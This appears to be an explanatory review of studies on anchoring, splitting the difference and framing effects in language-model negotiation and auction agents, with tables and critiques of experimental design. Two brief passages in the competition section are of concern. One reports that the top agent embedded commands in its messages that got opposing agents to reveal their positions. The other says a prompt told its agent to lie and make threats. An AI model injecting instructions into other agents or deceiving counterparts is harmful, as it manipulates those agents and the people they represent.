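The GPT-4o buyer made the same first two counteroffers whatever the opening (in the second run it named a range of $1,800 to $2,000). The seller came down by $400 in the baseline run but by only $300 after the high opening. The two deals differed by $300, of which $200 matches the higher opening and $100 comes from smaller concessions. The instruction to the seller therefore seems to have affected its concessions as well as its opening offer.

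The deals also differ in content. At $2,450, the seller offered to look into including some utilities and a more flexible lease, and the buyer's prompt allowed it to pay more if there were perks. Part of the extra money may have been a fair payment for these perks.

In all three of its runs, the GPT-4o buyer accepted the seller's last offer, while o1 kept countering until the seller accepted o1's offer. GPT-4o's behavior looks more like giving in early than misjudging what the apartment is worth. These four dialogues were hand-picked, but o1 also paid less than GPT-4o in 35 of 50 cases where the seller opened at the same price. Since o1 paid less at baseline too, that comparison is better evidence about its bargaining in general than about anchoring.

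### What an asking price tells a buyer

How far a buyer should move towards an asking price depends on how well that price predicts the seller's minimum, the lowest price the seller will accept. Suppose each seller opens at its minimum plus a mark-up, and that minimums and mark-ups vary independently and by the same amount. Half the variation in openings then comes from differences in minimums, so when an opening is $10 higher, a buyer should raise its estimate of the seller's minimum by $5. It is correct for the buyer's offers to follow the opening in this case.

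A habit of splitting the difference can produce the same numbers. If a seller opens at $550 and the buyer offers $400, they settle at $475. If the seller opens at $560 and the buyer still offers $400, they settle at $480. Raising the opening by $10 raises the final price by $5, which gives an anchoring index of 0.5 even though neither side has misjudged the item's value.

Language models do seem to split the difference when they bargain. Bianchi and colleagues found that GPT-4's new offers stayed close to the average of the two most recent ones. A seller who expects this can exploit it by opening higher. If the buyer's problem is a poor strategy rather than a biased estimate of the object's value, it should counter lower or hold out longer. Thinking harder about the value won't help much.

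The habit can also produce a plain error. Bianchi and colleagues gave some buyers a valuation about ten times the seller's cost. In 41% of games, these buyers responded to the seller's opening offer by bidding above it, compared with 11% for ordinary buyers. An asking price contains no information that could justify offering more. They suspect that GPT-4 acted as if it had to meet the seller in the middle, regardless of where the middle was.

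The results of Takenami and colleagues are harder to interpret as errors because their buyers were never given a reservation price, so a utility of −0.29 means that the buyer paid more than a limit it didn't know about. The condition with a warning is a somewhat better test because a buyer who knows that the opening offer is inflated should give it less weight. Buyers from all four of the original models still paid more than at baseline, but either tougher sellers or a habit of splitting the difference could produce that result.

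### Camera openings of $550 and $520

In the next experiment, the researchers set the opening price. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) presents a bargaining benchmark called AgoraBench. In one test, the seller of a camera opened at either $550 or $520, and in a third version the buyer made the first offer. The buyers were Gemini models Google released in 2023 and 2024. The last column divides the difference between the first two prices by $30, the gap between the openings.

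| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 | 0.18 |

The higher opening led to a higher price for all three buyers, and here a difference in the seller's costs can't explain it. But none of the indices is above 0.5, the value that splitting the difference would produce, so the test doesn't show a bias in judgement. Oh and colleagues ran only ten negotiations for each pairing of models and report no margins of error for these prices, so the $5.40 difference for Gemini 1.5 Flash could easily be noise.

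Changing the opening offer may also have changed the seller's expectations. In a camera negotiation that Oh and colleagues print in full, the seller's private reasoning treats $550 as the item's listed price. A seller that treats $520 as the listed price might settle for less, however the buyer responds.

The same prices appear in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), which presents BargainArena, apparently an earlier version of the benchmark. The two papers therefore count as one experiment.

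Making the first offer lowered the price for two of the buyers but raised it for Gemini 1.5 Flash. This may be because a first offer helps a buyer only if it is low. In the printed negotiation, a GPT-4o mini buyer with a budget of $500 answered the seller's $550 with an offer of $480. The camera had cost the seller $400, so the buyer's first offer conceded most of the $100 between the seller's cost and the buyer's budget. The buyer then lowered its offer to $475 and $450, went back up to $480, and bought the camera at that price. Oh and colleagues point out that people rarely lower their offers partway through a negotiation.

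AgoraBench's own scoring gives the opening some weight. One of its three components, called negotiation power, is the discount from the seller's opening as a share of the gap between the opening and the seller's cost:

negotiation power = (opening − deal) / (opening − cost)

If the camera cost the seller $400 and the buyer pays $450, the buyer scores 0.67 after an opening offer of $550 and 0.58 after one of $520, even though its financial outcome is the same. Oh and colleagues also told some buyers to maximise this score, which makes the seller's opening offer a reference point by design.

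A buyer can also make offers that ignore the opening offer. Oh and colleagues tested a formula that raises the buyer's offers steadily from 50% to 100% of its budget. They compared it with letting the model choose its own offers, using newer models as buyers against a DeepSeek-V3.2 seller and averaging over nine kinds of product.

| Buyer | Deals, own offers | Deals, formula | Profit per attempt, own offers | Profit per attempt, formula |
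|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.8% | 67.1% | $6.10 | $40.60 |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.6% | 50.4% | $22.50 | $25.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 12.2% | $14.40 | $6.30 |

The formula made Claude a far more profitable buyer. It made DeepSeek a worse one, because the seller often left before DeepSeek's offers had risen far enough. A buyer can therefore be unaffected by the seller's opening offer and still bargain badly.

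### A cleaner test

An experiment can separate bias from bargaining only if the opening offer carries no information and the buyer is given a reservation price. A researcher could set the reservation price at $500, toss a coin to choose between openings of $550 and $520, and tell the buyer about the coin toss.

Randomizing the opening offer isn't enough if the seller then bargains from it, because a sensible buyer would still have to respond to the seller's position. After the opening, the seller should follow a script, asking for $500, then $480, then $460 in every run, and the buyer should know that the opening doesn't affect those offers. If buyers still paid $6 more on average after a $550 opening, the anchoring index would be 0.2, and neither information in the opening nor the seller's toughness could explain the difference.

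Experimenters could tell a second group of buyers that the seller chose the opening offer. If this group's prices followed the offer more closely than the first group's, the difference would show how much of the usual effect comes from treating the offer as information. *Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness* (2023) used a related design with people, varying how much they knew about how the anchor was set.

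Recording every counteroffer would show whether the anchor's effect grows or fades from round to round. The experiment would also need a single-question version to show whether bargaining strengthens or weakens the effect. Neither Takenami and colleagues nor Oh and colleagues included such a version.

### Randomised first proposals in a mobile network

Random opening offers can also be used to keep agents from sticking to their own first proposals. In *Mitigating Anchoring Bias in LLM-Based Agents for Energy-Efficient 6G Autonomous Networks*, Chergui, Carballo González and colleagues (2026) simulated two agents dividing 60 MHz of radio bandwidth and 40 GHz of computing capacity. One agent managed ordinary mobile broadband and the other managed a service that tolerates very little delay. Both ran on a language model with one billion parameters and had up to five rounds to agree.

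An agent that asks for more capacity than it needs wastes energy, which engineers call over-provisioning. Chergui and colleagues attribute this waste to anchoring and describe the pull with an update rule:

next proposal = current proposal + adjustment − γ × (current proposal − first proposal)

The adjustment reflects the agent's needs and costs, and γ is the strength of the anchor. If γ is 0, the first proposal has no further effect. If γ is 0.2 and an agent has moved 5 MHz away from its first proposal, the anchor pulls it back by 1 MHz in the next round. Chergui and colleagues offer the rule as an analogy for how the language model behaves.

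The experiment compared two ways of opening over 200 trials. In the fixed version, the agent used a simulation of the network to estimate its needs and opened about 5% above that estimate. In the randomised version, the opening offer came from a truncated Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve with hard limits on both sides. If the broadband agent needed 20 MHz, it would open at about 21 MHz in the fixed version and somewhere between 12 and 22 MHz, most often near 18, in the randomised version.

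Randomised openings saved more energy than fixed openings, up to 25% of what the network would use at full power. Chergui and colleagues give no average saving. Both versions kept delays within the required limits, but average delays were longer with randomised openings because the agents left less capacity unused.

The experiment can't show that randomness helped, because the random openings were also lower. The broadband agent's most likely opening was 10% below its estimated need, and the other agent's was 2% below. If final allocations stay close to first proposals, starting lower will save energy with or without a random draw. A fixed opening at 18 MHz would have been the right comparison.

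The rules of the negotiation could also keep agents near their first proposals, even if the language model has no bias. The program accepts an allocation as soon as it fits within the network's capacity and satisfies both agents. Two slightly generous openings can therefore end the negotiation in the first round, before either agent has a reason to revise its request.

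## Opening offers and final terms in large sets of negotiations

Most records of bargaining between language-model agents come from studies that let the agents choose their own opening offers. Some of these studies cover thousands of negotiations, so they can estimate quite precisely how well the opening offer predicts the final terms. But a larger sample doesn't rule out the possibility that other factors, such as the seller's cost, could affect both.

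### Bargaining over an order

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, recorded 9,840 negotiations between a seller that makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer that resells it for $60. The two agents have to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer orders before it knows how many units its customers will want. Demand averages 80 units in half the negotiations and 40 in the other half, with a standard deviation of 10 in both. Only the buyer knows which case applies, and the seller learns from its prompt that both are equally likely. The agents take turns for up to ten rounds, and both earn nothing if they fail to agree. Each agent knows how much both sides lose by waiting. A round of delay leaves an agent with 90%, 70% or 40% of its profit, depending on the condition.

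The two sides together earn the most when the order equals average demand, because the last unit then costs $30 to make and has an even chance of selling for $60. The best orders are therefore 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low. The payment only divides the profit. With an order of 40, a low-demand buyer expects about $2,161 in sales and the seller spends $1,200, so any payment between those two figures gives both an expected profit.

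In the main experiment, each of nine models negotiated 240 times with a copy of itself, for 2,160 negotiations in total. The models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI; Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google; and Qwen3-Max, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-14B from Alibaba. The buyer opened in half the negotiations and the seller in the other half. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time, after about three rounds on average. The remaining 7,680 negotiations paired different models or changed the rules. The table gives the correlations between opening and final terms.

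| Who opens | Buyers included | Quantity | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | All | 0.911 | 0.862 |
| Buyer | High demand | 0.349 | 0.687 |
| Buyer | Low demand | 0.310 | 0.628 |
| Seller | All | 0.164 | 0.381 |
| Seller | High demand | 0.435 | 0.725 |
| Seller | Low demand | 0.269 | 0.478 |

Across all buyers, the buyer's opening offer predicts the final deal much better than the seller's does, and Liang and Xu describe the seller's openings as weaker anchors. The same is true among low-demand buyers, but among high-demand buyers the seller's opening predicts both terms slightly better.

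### Mixing two kinds of buyer

The large differences between the "all" rows and the others come from mixing two kinds of buyer. When high-demand buyers opened, they asked for 77.8 units on average, while low-demand buyers asked for 41.6. A buyer's opening therefore largely reveals its type. A buyer that expects to sell 80 units could ask for 40 to hide its strong position, but if the seller agreed, the buyer would lose about half its sales. A low-demand buyer has a reason to be open about its demand, since a seller should accept a smaller payment if it believes demand is low. Sellers couldn't know which kind of buyer they faced, and their openings averaged 60.5 units, almost exactly halfway between the two best orders.

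An invented example shows how mixing can push a correlation in either direction.

| Who opens | Opening and final quantities | Correlation within each type | Correlation over all deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Low demand: opens at 38 or 42, ends at 38 or 42 at random. High demand: opens at 78 or 82, ends at 78 or 82 at random | 0 | 0.99 |
| Seller | Opens at 58: ends at 38 (low demand) or 78 (high). Opens at 62: ends at 42 (low) or 82 (high) | 1 | 0.10 |

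When the buyer opens in this example, the opening has no influence on the final quantity. The overall correlation between the two is still almost perfect, because we can infer the type from the opening, and the type roughly determines the final quantity. When the seller opens, four extra units in the opening always add four units to the final quantity, but the 40-unit gap between the two types hides this effect.

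The real figure of 0.911 is mostly of the first kind. When the buyer opened, final quantities averaged 74.3 for high demand and 41.9 for low demand, with standard deviations of 9.4 and 4.8. The correlation between a buyer's type and the final quantity is half the gap between the two averages divided by the overall standard deviation:

16.2 / √(16.2² + (9.4² + 4.8²) / 2) ≈ 0.91

Someone who knew only the buyer's type could therefore predict the final quantity about as well as someone who knew only the opening offer.

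Liang and Xu did assign which side opened, which allows a better test. For low-demand buyers, the opening averaged about 60.5 units when the seller went first and 41.6 when the buyer did, but final orders averaged 40.0 and 41.9 respectively. For high-demand buyers, the seller's opening was about 17 units lower than their own, but final orders averaged 74.4 when the seller opened and 74.3 when the buyer did. If the first quantity had a strong effect, the seller's openings should have moved both groups' final orders towards 60, and they didn't. This is fairly good evidence against lasting anchoring on quantity in this game, although the two conditions differ in who proposed the opening quantity as well as in its size. Anchoring on quantity may also be easy to avoid, because there is a best answer and the buyer has the information to find it.

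The payment has no such answer, but who made the first offer made little difference to it either. Buyers kept 54.1% of the joint profit when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did. An anchoring index can't be calculated from these figures without the average opening payments.

### What else links an opening to a deal

The payment correlations within each type, from 0.48 to 0.73, still combine nine models and four settings for the cost of delay, both of which affect prices. The average price per unit was $45.18 when waiting was much more expensive for the buyer than for the seller, and $37.44 when the reverse was true. A buyer in a hurry has good reason to open and settle higher. Models also bargain differently. When each model bargained against a copy of itself, GPT-5.2 buyers kept 38% of the joint profit and Qwen3-Max buyers kept 91%. If these differences affect first offers as well as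 last ones, mixing models raises the correlation just as mixing buyers does. Liang and Xu treat the correlations as a description of how different terms adjust during bargaining.

Ríos and colleagues tried to remove differences in the agents' valuations by rescaling every price:

rescaled price = (price − seller's cost) / (buyer's value − seller's cost)

Prices here are rescaled so that 0 is the seller's cost and 1 is the most the item is worth to the buyer. In 100 games in which each model played against itself, the rank correlation between the opening offer and the agreed price was about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

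Rescaling can create a correlation where there was none. Suppose the seller always opens at 50 and the two sides always settle at 45. The opening never changes, so it can't explain any difference between deals. With a cost of 20 and a buyer's value of 60, the rescaled opening is 0.75 and the rescaled deal is 0.625. With a cost of 40 and a value of 80, they are 0.25 and 0.125. The rescaled figures fall together because both are calculated from the same cost and value. This may well have happened in the real games, where the sellers' openings clustered at 50 and other multiples of five across a range of costs. Ríos and colleagues call that clustering "semantic anchoring", but the seller has no earlier number to anchor on, so a preference for round numbers is a simpler description.

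A correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect. If every extra $10 in the opening offer added exactly $1 to the final price, the correlation would be 1 and the anchoring index 0.1. Ríos and colleagues have some evidence on size, because their points lie close to the line where the final price equals the opening offer. Buyers often paid nearly what the seller first asked, though this could again be because they gave in early.

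Failed negotiations are another problem, because they have no final price and drop out of the calculation. Liang and Xu's agents almost always agreed, so this has little effect on their results. It matters more in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), where just under a third of about 120,000 negotiations ended without a deal. The study ran a competition in which 253 participants from more than 50 countries each wrote a prompt for a negotiating agent, and every agent met every other. The agents bargained over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer.

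Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. In the lease and job negotiations, each additional point of warmth was associated with 2.6 more points for the agent when failed negotiations were included, but 0.6 fewer points among completed deals. Warmer agents closed more deals but got slightly less from each. A high opening offer could have the opposite effect, improving the terms of completed deals while causing more negotiations to fail, so a correlation over completed deals alone would miss the failures.

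The competition paper has no analysis of first offers, and its closest measure is dominance. The prompt that scored 100 for dominance told its agent to begin with extreme demands, but also to lie, make threats and attack the other side's arguments, so its results can't be attributed to the opening alone. In completed deals for the chair, more dominant agents got slightly better prices, but the difference could be due to chance. The agent that claimed the most value in the competition instead put commands in its messages that got opposing agents to reveal their bargaining positions, so it had little need to infer anything from an opening offer.

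A company can use a correlation between first and last offers to forecast its deals, whatever causes the correlation. A correlation near zero among otherwise similar negotiations would also be evidence against first offers having a strong effect on last ones. But a high correlation could come from anchoring, private information, impatience, a model's habits or one side conceding early, and collecting more negotiations of the same kind wouldn't show which.

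### Are stronger models less anchored?

Ríos and colleagues conclude that better reasoning has not removed anchoring. Their two correlations give no sign of improvement, since neither is lower than the 0.716 that Bianchi and colleagues found for GPT-4. But they tested only two models, both strong, and the difference between them depends on temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Claude's correlation rose from 0.71 at a temperature of 0 to 0.90 at a temperature of 1, while Gemini's stayed between 0.90 and 0.92.

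A high correlation between opening offers and final terms also did not go with poor bargaining. In separate games among six models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only one that tended to earn more than its opponents as both buyer and seller. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles, but we have no correlation for it, so we can't say whether its deals followed the opening offer more closely.

The competition can't settle the question either, because every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. The best overall prompt included instructions to prepare before bargaining, partly by setting an acceptable price range and a walk-away point. The agent using it ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed. Setting a limit in advance is a sensible defence against a misleading first offer, but this was a single prompt with many other instructions, so the limit may not explain the agent's ranking.

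Liang and Xu compared strong and weak models on several outcomes, but their correlations pool all nine models. The clearest difference was in avoiding bad contracts. The three weakest models accepted terms that lost money for at least one side in 19.2% of deals, while the three strongest never did. In matches between the strongest models of each company, Gemini 3 Pro opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the joint profit and ended with 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Against a copy of itself, it kept only 54% as a buyer. Liang and Xu suggest that aggressive openings succeed against models that don't respond aggressively. That is plausible, but Gemini's reasoning was also more explicit about the cost of delay, and nobody tested it with more modest openings.

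*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a benchmark that could provide a better answer. Each model haggles over a price with a program that has a hidden reservation price, urgency and bargaining stance. GPT-5.2 puts the program's decisions into words but doesn't influence them. The harshness of the program's opening varies at random, and all 13 models faced the same 1,800 episodes, so none got easier openings than another.

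Each of the program's later offers moves part of the way from its previous offer to its reservation price. Suppose it moves 20% of the way each time. If the program is selling and opens $20 higher, its next three offers will be $16, $12.80 and $10.24 higher, before any random variation, so even an ideal buyer may have to pay more. Zhang and colleagues know the program's rules, so they can calculate the best possible strategy. A researcher could then compare how much more a model pays after a harsh opening with how much more a buyer using that strategy would pay. The benchmark's main results average over harsh and mild openings, so they don't include this comparison.

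The models differed widely in bargaining skill. When a deal was possible, Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69% of the available gain, GPT-5.5 captured 61% and GPT-4o-mini 19%. A simple rule that moved 30% of the way to its own limit with each offer captured 39%. Zhang and colleagues also sort the models into styles such as "anchor-and-hold", but these labels describe the offers a model makes and don't measure how far it follows the other side's offers.

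In every round, the models stated their beliefs about the program's reservation price, urgency and stance. For the strongest models, the combined error in these beliefs stayed flat or grew over ten rounds, with stance contributing the largest share. This weakens the argument that models will correct an early misjudgement as a longer negotiation gives them more evidence. It doesn't mean that the models stuck to the opening price, since they could have been wrong for many other reasons.

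In another version of the benchmark, the models saw a reference price and a price range for a product from an Amazon catalogue. Stronger models tended to do better with this information, and weaker models tended to do worse. Zhang and colleagues call the reference price an anchor, but it carries real information about the product, so using it well shows skill rather than bias.

### Real goods at Anthropic

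Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides the nearest evidence with real stakes. It describes a market the company ran among its staff in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to bargain. Each employee had a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in the company's Slack without checking with the people they represented.

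Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Participants exchanged the goods and money agreed in one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. They learned which run was real only after completing a survey about all four.

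Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. Among the 161 items that sold in at least two runs, an Opus seller received $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Models were assigned at random, so this is good evidence about the effect of the model, though the runs that included Haiku never led to an actual exchange. Participants rated Opus and Haiku deals as equally fair.

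Opus's advantage may come partly from its asking prices. It listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers raised the price to $65. Haiku listed the same ruby at $40 and accepted $35. The asking prices differed by $20 and the final prices by $30, which would give an anchoring index of 1.5 if only the asking price had differed, but the models and the competition among buyers differed too. In another deal, one Opus agent asked $75 for a broken folding bike, another offered $55, and they settled at the midpoint, $65. Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

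Instructions to bargain hard had little effect of their own. Items from sellers who asked for aggressive tactics sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After accounting for the asking prices, Anthropic found no statistically significant effect of the instructions on sale prices. Aggressive sellers weren't more likely to make a sale, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

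Project Deal did not measure anchoring, because people ask more for better things and Anthropic did not assign the asking prices. The ratio of the $6 to the $26, 0.23, is therefore not an anchoring index. Because the same goods went on sale in four parallel markets, Anthropic could quite easily have measured anchoring by giving each item a higher asking price in one of the two all-Opus runs, chosen at random, and a lower one in the other, then comparing what buyers paid.

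## Auctions in which the best bid is known

In most bargaining experiments nobody knows the right price, so researchers cannot easily tell how much of a buyer's movement towards an asking price is a mistake. A second-price auction avoids this problem because a bidder who knows how much it values the item should bid exactly that amount, whatever the others do. Every bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

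The table shows the results of three possible bids by a bidder who values the item at $30, when the highest rival bid is $25 and when it is $35.

| Bid | Highest rival bid is $25 | Highest rival bid is $35 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | loses, earns $0 | loses, earns $0 |
| $30 | wins, pays $25, earns $5 | loses, earns $0 |
| $40 | wins, pays $25, earns $5 | wins, pays $35, loses $5 |

Bidding $20 gives up a profit of $5 in the first case, and bidding $40 leads to a loss in the second. No bid does better than $30 in either case, or against any other rival bid, because a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not the price the bidder pays.

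*Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) breaks the argument for bidding one's value into steps of one unit. If ties count as losses, raising a bid by $1 matters only when the highest rival bid equals the old bid, in which case the bidder now wins and pays that amount. For a bidder who values the item at $30, going from $20 to $21 can only help, by winning the item at a $10 profit, while going from $31 to $32 can only hurt, by winning it at a $1 loss. Comparing $30 directly with $20 is harder because the bidder has to check every rival bid in between.

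Loss aversion doesn't change the best bid if the bidder judges each auction by its overall profit, since a bid of $30 already rules out a loss. Ordinary caution about risk can't justify a lower bid either, although it could justify choosing sure coins over a gamble. The proof assumes an honest seller, but *Open vs. Sealed* (2026) points out that a seller can plant a false bid to push up the price.

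### Five ways to describe the payoffs

Zhu, Shah and Parkes used this benchmark in *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) to test GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. Although the paper appeared in September 2026, they chose models from 2024 and early 2025 because these still made enough mistakes to study. Each auction had three bidders, whose values were random whole numbers from $0 to $49. Every bidder wrote a short plan and then a bid.

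Zhu and colleagues rewrote the description of the payoffs in several ways while keeping the rules the same. A negative mean deviation in the table shows that bids were below value on average. The last column leaves out the direction of each error, so overbids and underbids can't cancel out. That column's baseline comes from a slightly different set of auctions.

| Wording | What the prompt does | Mean deviation | Mean size of error |
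|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | gives the rules | −$2.67 | $3.13 |
| Gain | presents all outcomes as gains from zero | −$2.51 | $3.06 |
| Loss | gives the bidder a starting sum and presents outcomes as losses from it | −$3.44 | $3.73 |
| Endowment | gives the bidder a starting sum and deducts the payment from it | −$3.40 | $4.00 |
| Willingness to pay | compares the lowest acceptable selling price with the highest acceptable buying price | −$2.17 | $2.46 |

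Bids averaged $0.93 less with the loss wording than with the gain wording, a difference of about 4% of the average value. Zhu and colleagues call the effects inconsistent because no wording reliably brought bids closer to value, and the small improvements from the gain and willingness-to-pay wordings depended on the model. After they corrected for testing 20 prompt changes, none of the payoff wordings had a statistically significant effect on the size of the errors, though this doesn't rule out a small framing effect.

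The wordings also do more than describe the same auction in different terms. The gain version tells bidders that they cannot lose money, which is false for any bidder that bids above its value. The loss version tells them to think carefully about what they might lose, which is also advice to be careful.

Zhu and colleagues say that the lower bids under the loss and endowment wordings are the opposite of what loss aversion would naively predict. But loss aversion should raise bids if the bidder sees missing out on the item as a loss, and lower them if the bidder sees the payment as a loss and the item as a separate gain. In the second case, the 1992 value function with a loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 predicts a maximum bid of about $12 for an item worth $30. The models' bids fell by less than a dollar, a small fraction of the predicted drop. In a single-question test of four small models,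 *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found the reverse of the human endowment effect, with selling prices below buying prices.

### The same wordings in school matching

Zhu and colleagues also tried the wordings on a task without money. Four students each rank four schools, and each school has one place and a fixed priority order for the students. Students apply to their first choice, schools provisionally keep the applicant with the highest priority, and rejected students apply to their next choice until nobody is rejected. Under these rules, called deferred acceptance, a student can't do better than to submit their true ranking. The prompt gave each model its true ranking, so the model only had to copy that ranking to play optimally.

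With the ordinary description, the models put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order. Most of the other wordings raised this error rate. The willingness-to-pay wording produced the smallest errors in the auctions but the largest here, at about 12.6%. Claude was particularly sensitive to the changes in wording. A stable framing bias should not reduce errors in one task and increase them in another. A simpler explanation is that mentioning buying and selling prices interferes with ranking schools.

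The prompt also ranked the schools by general popularity. Students should ignore this ranking, but it could act as an anchor. Zhu and colleagues kept it the same in every run, so its influence can't be separated from other causes of error.

### Why the models underbid

The written plans suggest that underbidding in second-price auctions comes mostly from using a strategy suited to first-price auctions. The most common plan was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin. This makes sense in a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, but has no benefit in a second-price auction, where someone else's bid sets the price. GPT-4o said it intended to do this in 66% of its first-price plans and 68% of its second-price plans. Plans are not a complete record of how a model reaches its answer, but when a plan included a dollar amount, the bid almost always matched it.

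Some plans used an irrelevant number that the model had supplied itself. In one, GPT-4o had a value of $33, assumed that the others would bid $25 to $30, and bid $31. Prompting the models to think about the other players' behaviour increased the average error from $3.16 to $3.93. This looks somewhat like anchoring, but the prompt may instead have encouraged the models to compete when they had no reason to.

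People tend to overbid in these auctions. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024, last revised September 2026) compared five models with published laboratory experiments. In one of those experiments, 67% of human bids were above the bidder's value and 6% were below. Among model bids that missed the value by more than 2%, 81% of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini 2.0 Flash's were too low, while about two-thirds of Claude 3.5 Haiku's were too high. GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly its value. Wording that makes people bid more truthfully by lowering their bids could therefore make most of these models bid less truthfully.

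### One bid or many small decisions

Changing the auction format had a much larger effect than changing the description of gains and losses. In the second format, the price starts at zero and rises by $0.50 at a time. At each price, every remaining bidder chooses whether to stay or leave. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which the second-to-last bidder left. The best strategy is to stay until the price reaches one's value. If every bidder does this, the winner and price are essentially the same as with sealed bids.

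| Model | Mean deviation, sealed bid | Mean deviation, rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |

A winner never leaves the auction, so its limit is unknown, and only the losers' exit prices can be compared with their values. Losers tend to have lower values, and with three random values, the lower two average about three-quarters of the overall average. If a model always underbids by the same percentage, its average error in dollars would therefore shrink by a quarter even if the format made no difference. That would take Gemma only from −$5.3 to about −$4.0, so its improvement must be real, but it would take Gemini from −$1.6 to −$1.2, which accounts for all of its improvement.

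This is one of the few experiments with a matched single-decision version, which uses the same models, values, payment rule and scale. For Gemma and GPT-4o, the underbidding nearly disappeared when the decision was split into steps.

The steps help because the decision at each one is easier. Suppose the price is $20 and the bidder's value is $30. Leaving earns nothing, and staying with a plan to leave at $30 earns nothing at worst. The worst result of the right choice is therefore as good as the best result of the wrong one, which economists call obvious strategy-proofness. Sealed bids lack this property. A bid of $30 may earn nothing, while a bid of $26 may earn a large profit if the rivals bid little, so a bidder has to compare the two bids against the same rival bids to see that $30 is better.

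Splitting a decision into steps can also do harm, as in Tversky and Kahneman's two-stage game, where people neglected the chance of never reaching the second stage. In a rising-price auction, by contrast, the bidder sees the two numbers it needs at each decision, the current price and its own value for the item. The number of steps matters less than whether each step makes the relevant comparison easier or hides part of the problem.

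More steps also give more chances for a mistake. A bidder with a value of $30 may have to answer about 60 questions, and one wrong "leave" is final. If it wrongly left on 1% of questions, it would drop out early in about 45% of auctions that lasted that long. The small deviations in the table mean that the models rarely did this. They were less reliable in a stepwise version of the school task, which asked whether a particular school was the student's favourite among those left. Claude got 16 of 194 decisions wrong, usually by turning down its favourite, while Gemma got 3 of 210 wrong and the other two models made no errors. These rates can't be compared directly with the 4.2% for complete rankings, because they count different things.

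Part of the benefit may come just from how the auction is described. Shah and colleagues kept the sealed bid but told the models to treat it as an automatic exit price in a simulated rising-price auction. GPT-4o's average error fell from 11.8% to 6.2% of the average value, and Gemma's fell from 26.3% to 13.5%. Claude's barely fell, from 8.1% to 7.1%, and Gemini's rose from 5.0% to 9.3%. Zhu and colleagues also kept the format, and reduced the mean deviation from −$2.67 to −$1.13 by explaining what happens if a bid wins or loses and stating that the bid doesn't set the price.

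In experiments with people, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2021) found that making decisions step by step had no significant effect of its own. Seeing the price rise and learning when other bidders dropped out improved bidding. Zhu and colleagues didn't tell the models when other bidders dropped out, so this information can't explain the models' improvement.

Zhu and colleagues did not combine the rising price with the gain and loss wordings. Raising the price in steps can remove much of the underbidding in some models, but we don't know whether it would remove a framing effect. A bidder comparing a price of $20 with a value of $30 seems unlikely to drop out because the prompt mentions losses, but nobody has tested this.

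### More capable models and a "price to win"

In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues report results for GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the ordinary rules, these models' bids differed from their values by only $0.03 on average, so explaining the payoffs could barely improve the bids. Many of the models' plans contained a correct proof that bidding one's value is best. Zhu and colleagues do not report how these models bid under the gain and loss wordings.

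One equivalent description still caused large errors. In it, the highest rival bid set a bidder's "price to win", which the bidder would pay if they bid more. The average gap between bid and value rose from zero to $8.70 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from $0.12 to $2.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected. In 145 plans, Claude instead worked out the best bid for a first-price auction. With three bidders, that is two-thirds of the value, or $20 for an item worth $30.

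This is a framing effect in the broad sense, and it is much larger than any of the gain and loss effects in the older models. But it has nothing to do with loss aversion, because Claude's mistake was to misidentify the auction. Wording also affected Claude's bidding when the price rose during the auction. The price at which it dropped out differed from its value by an average of $2.12 when the prompt described the bidders' values as related, compared with $0.49 when it described them as independent.

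GPT-5-mini failed in a different way in Shah and colleagues' rising-price auctions. It stated the best strategy at the start but never completed the series of stay-or-leave decisions, so the researchers recorded no bids.

### From one auction to many

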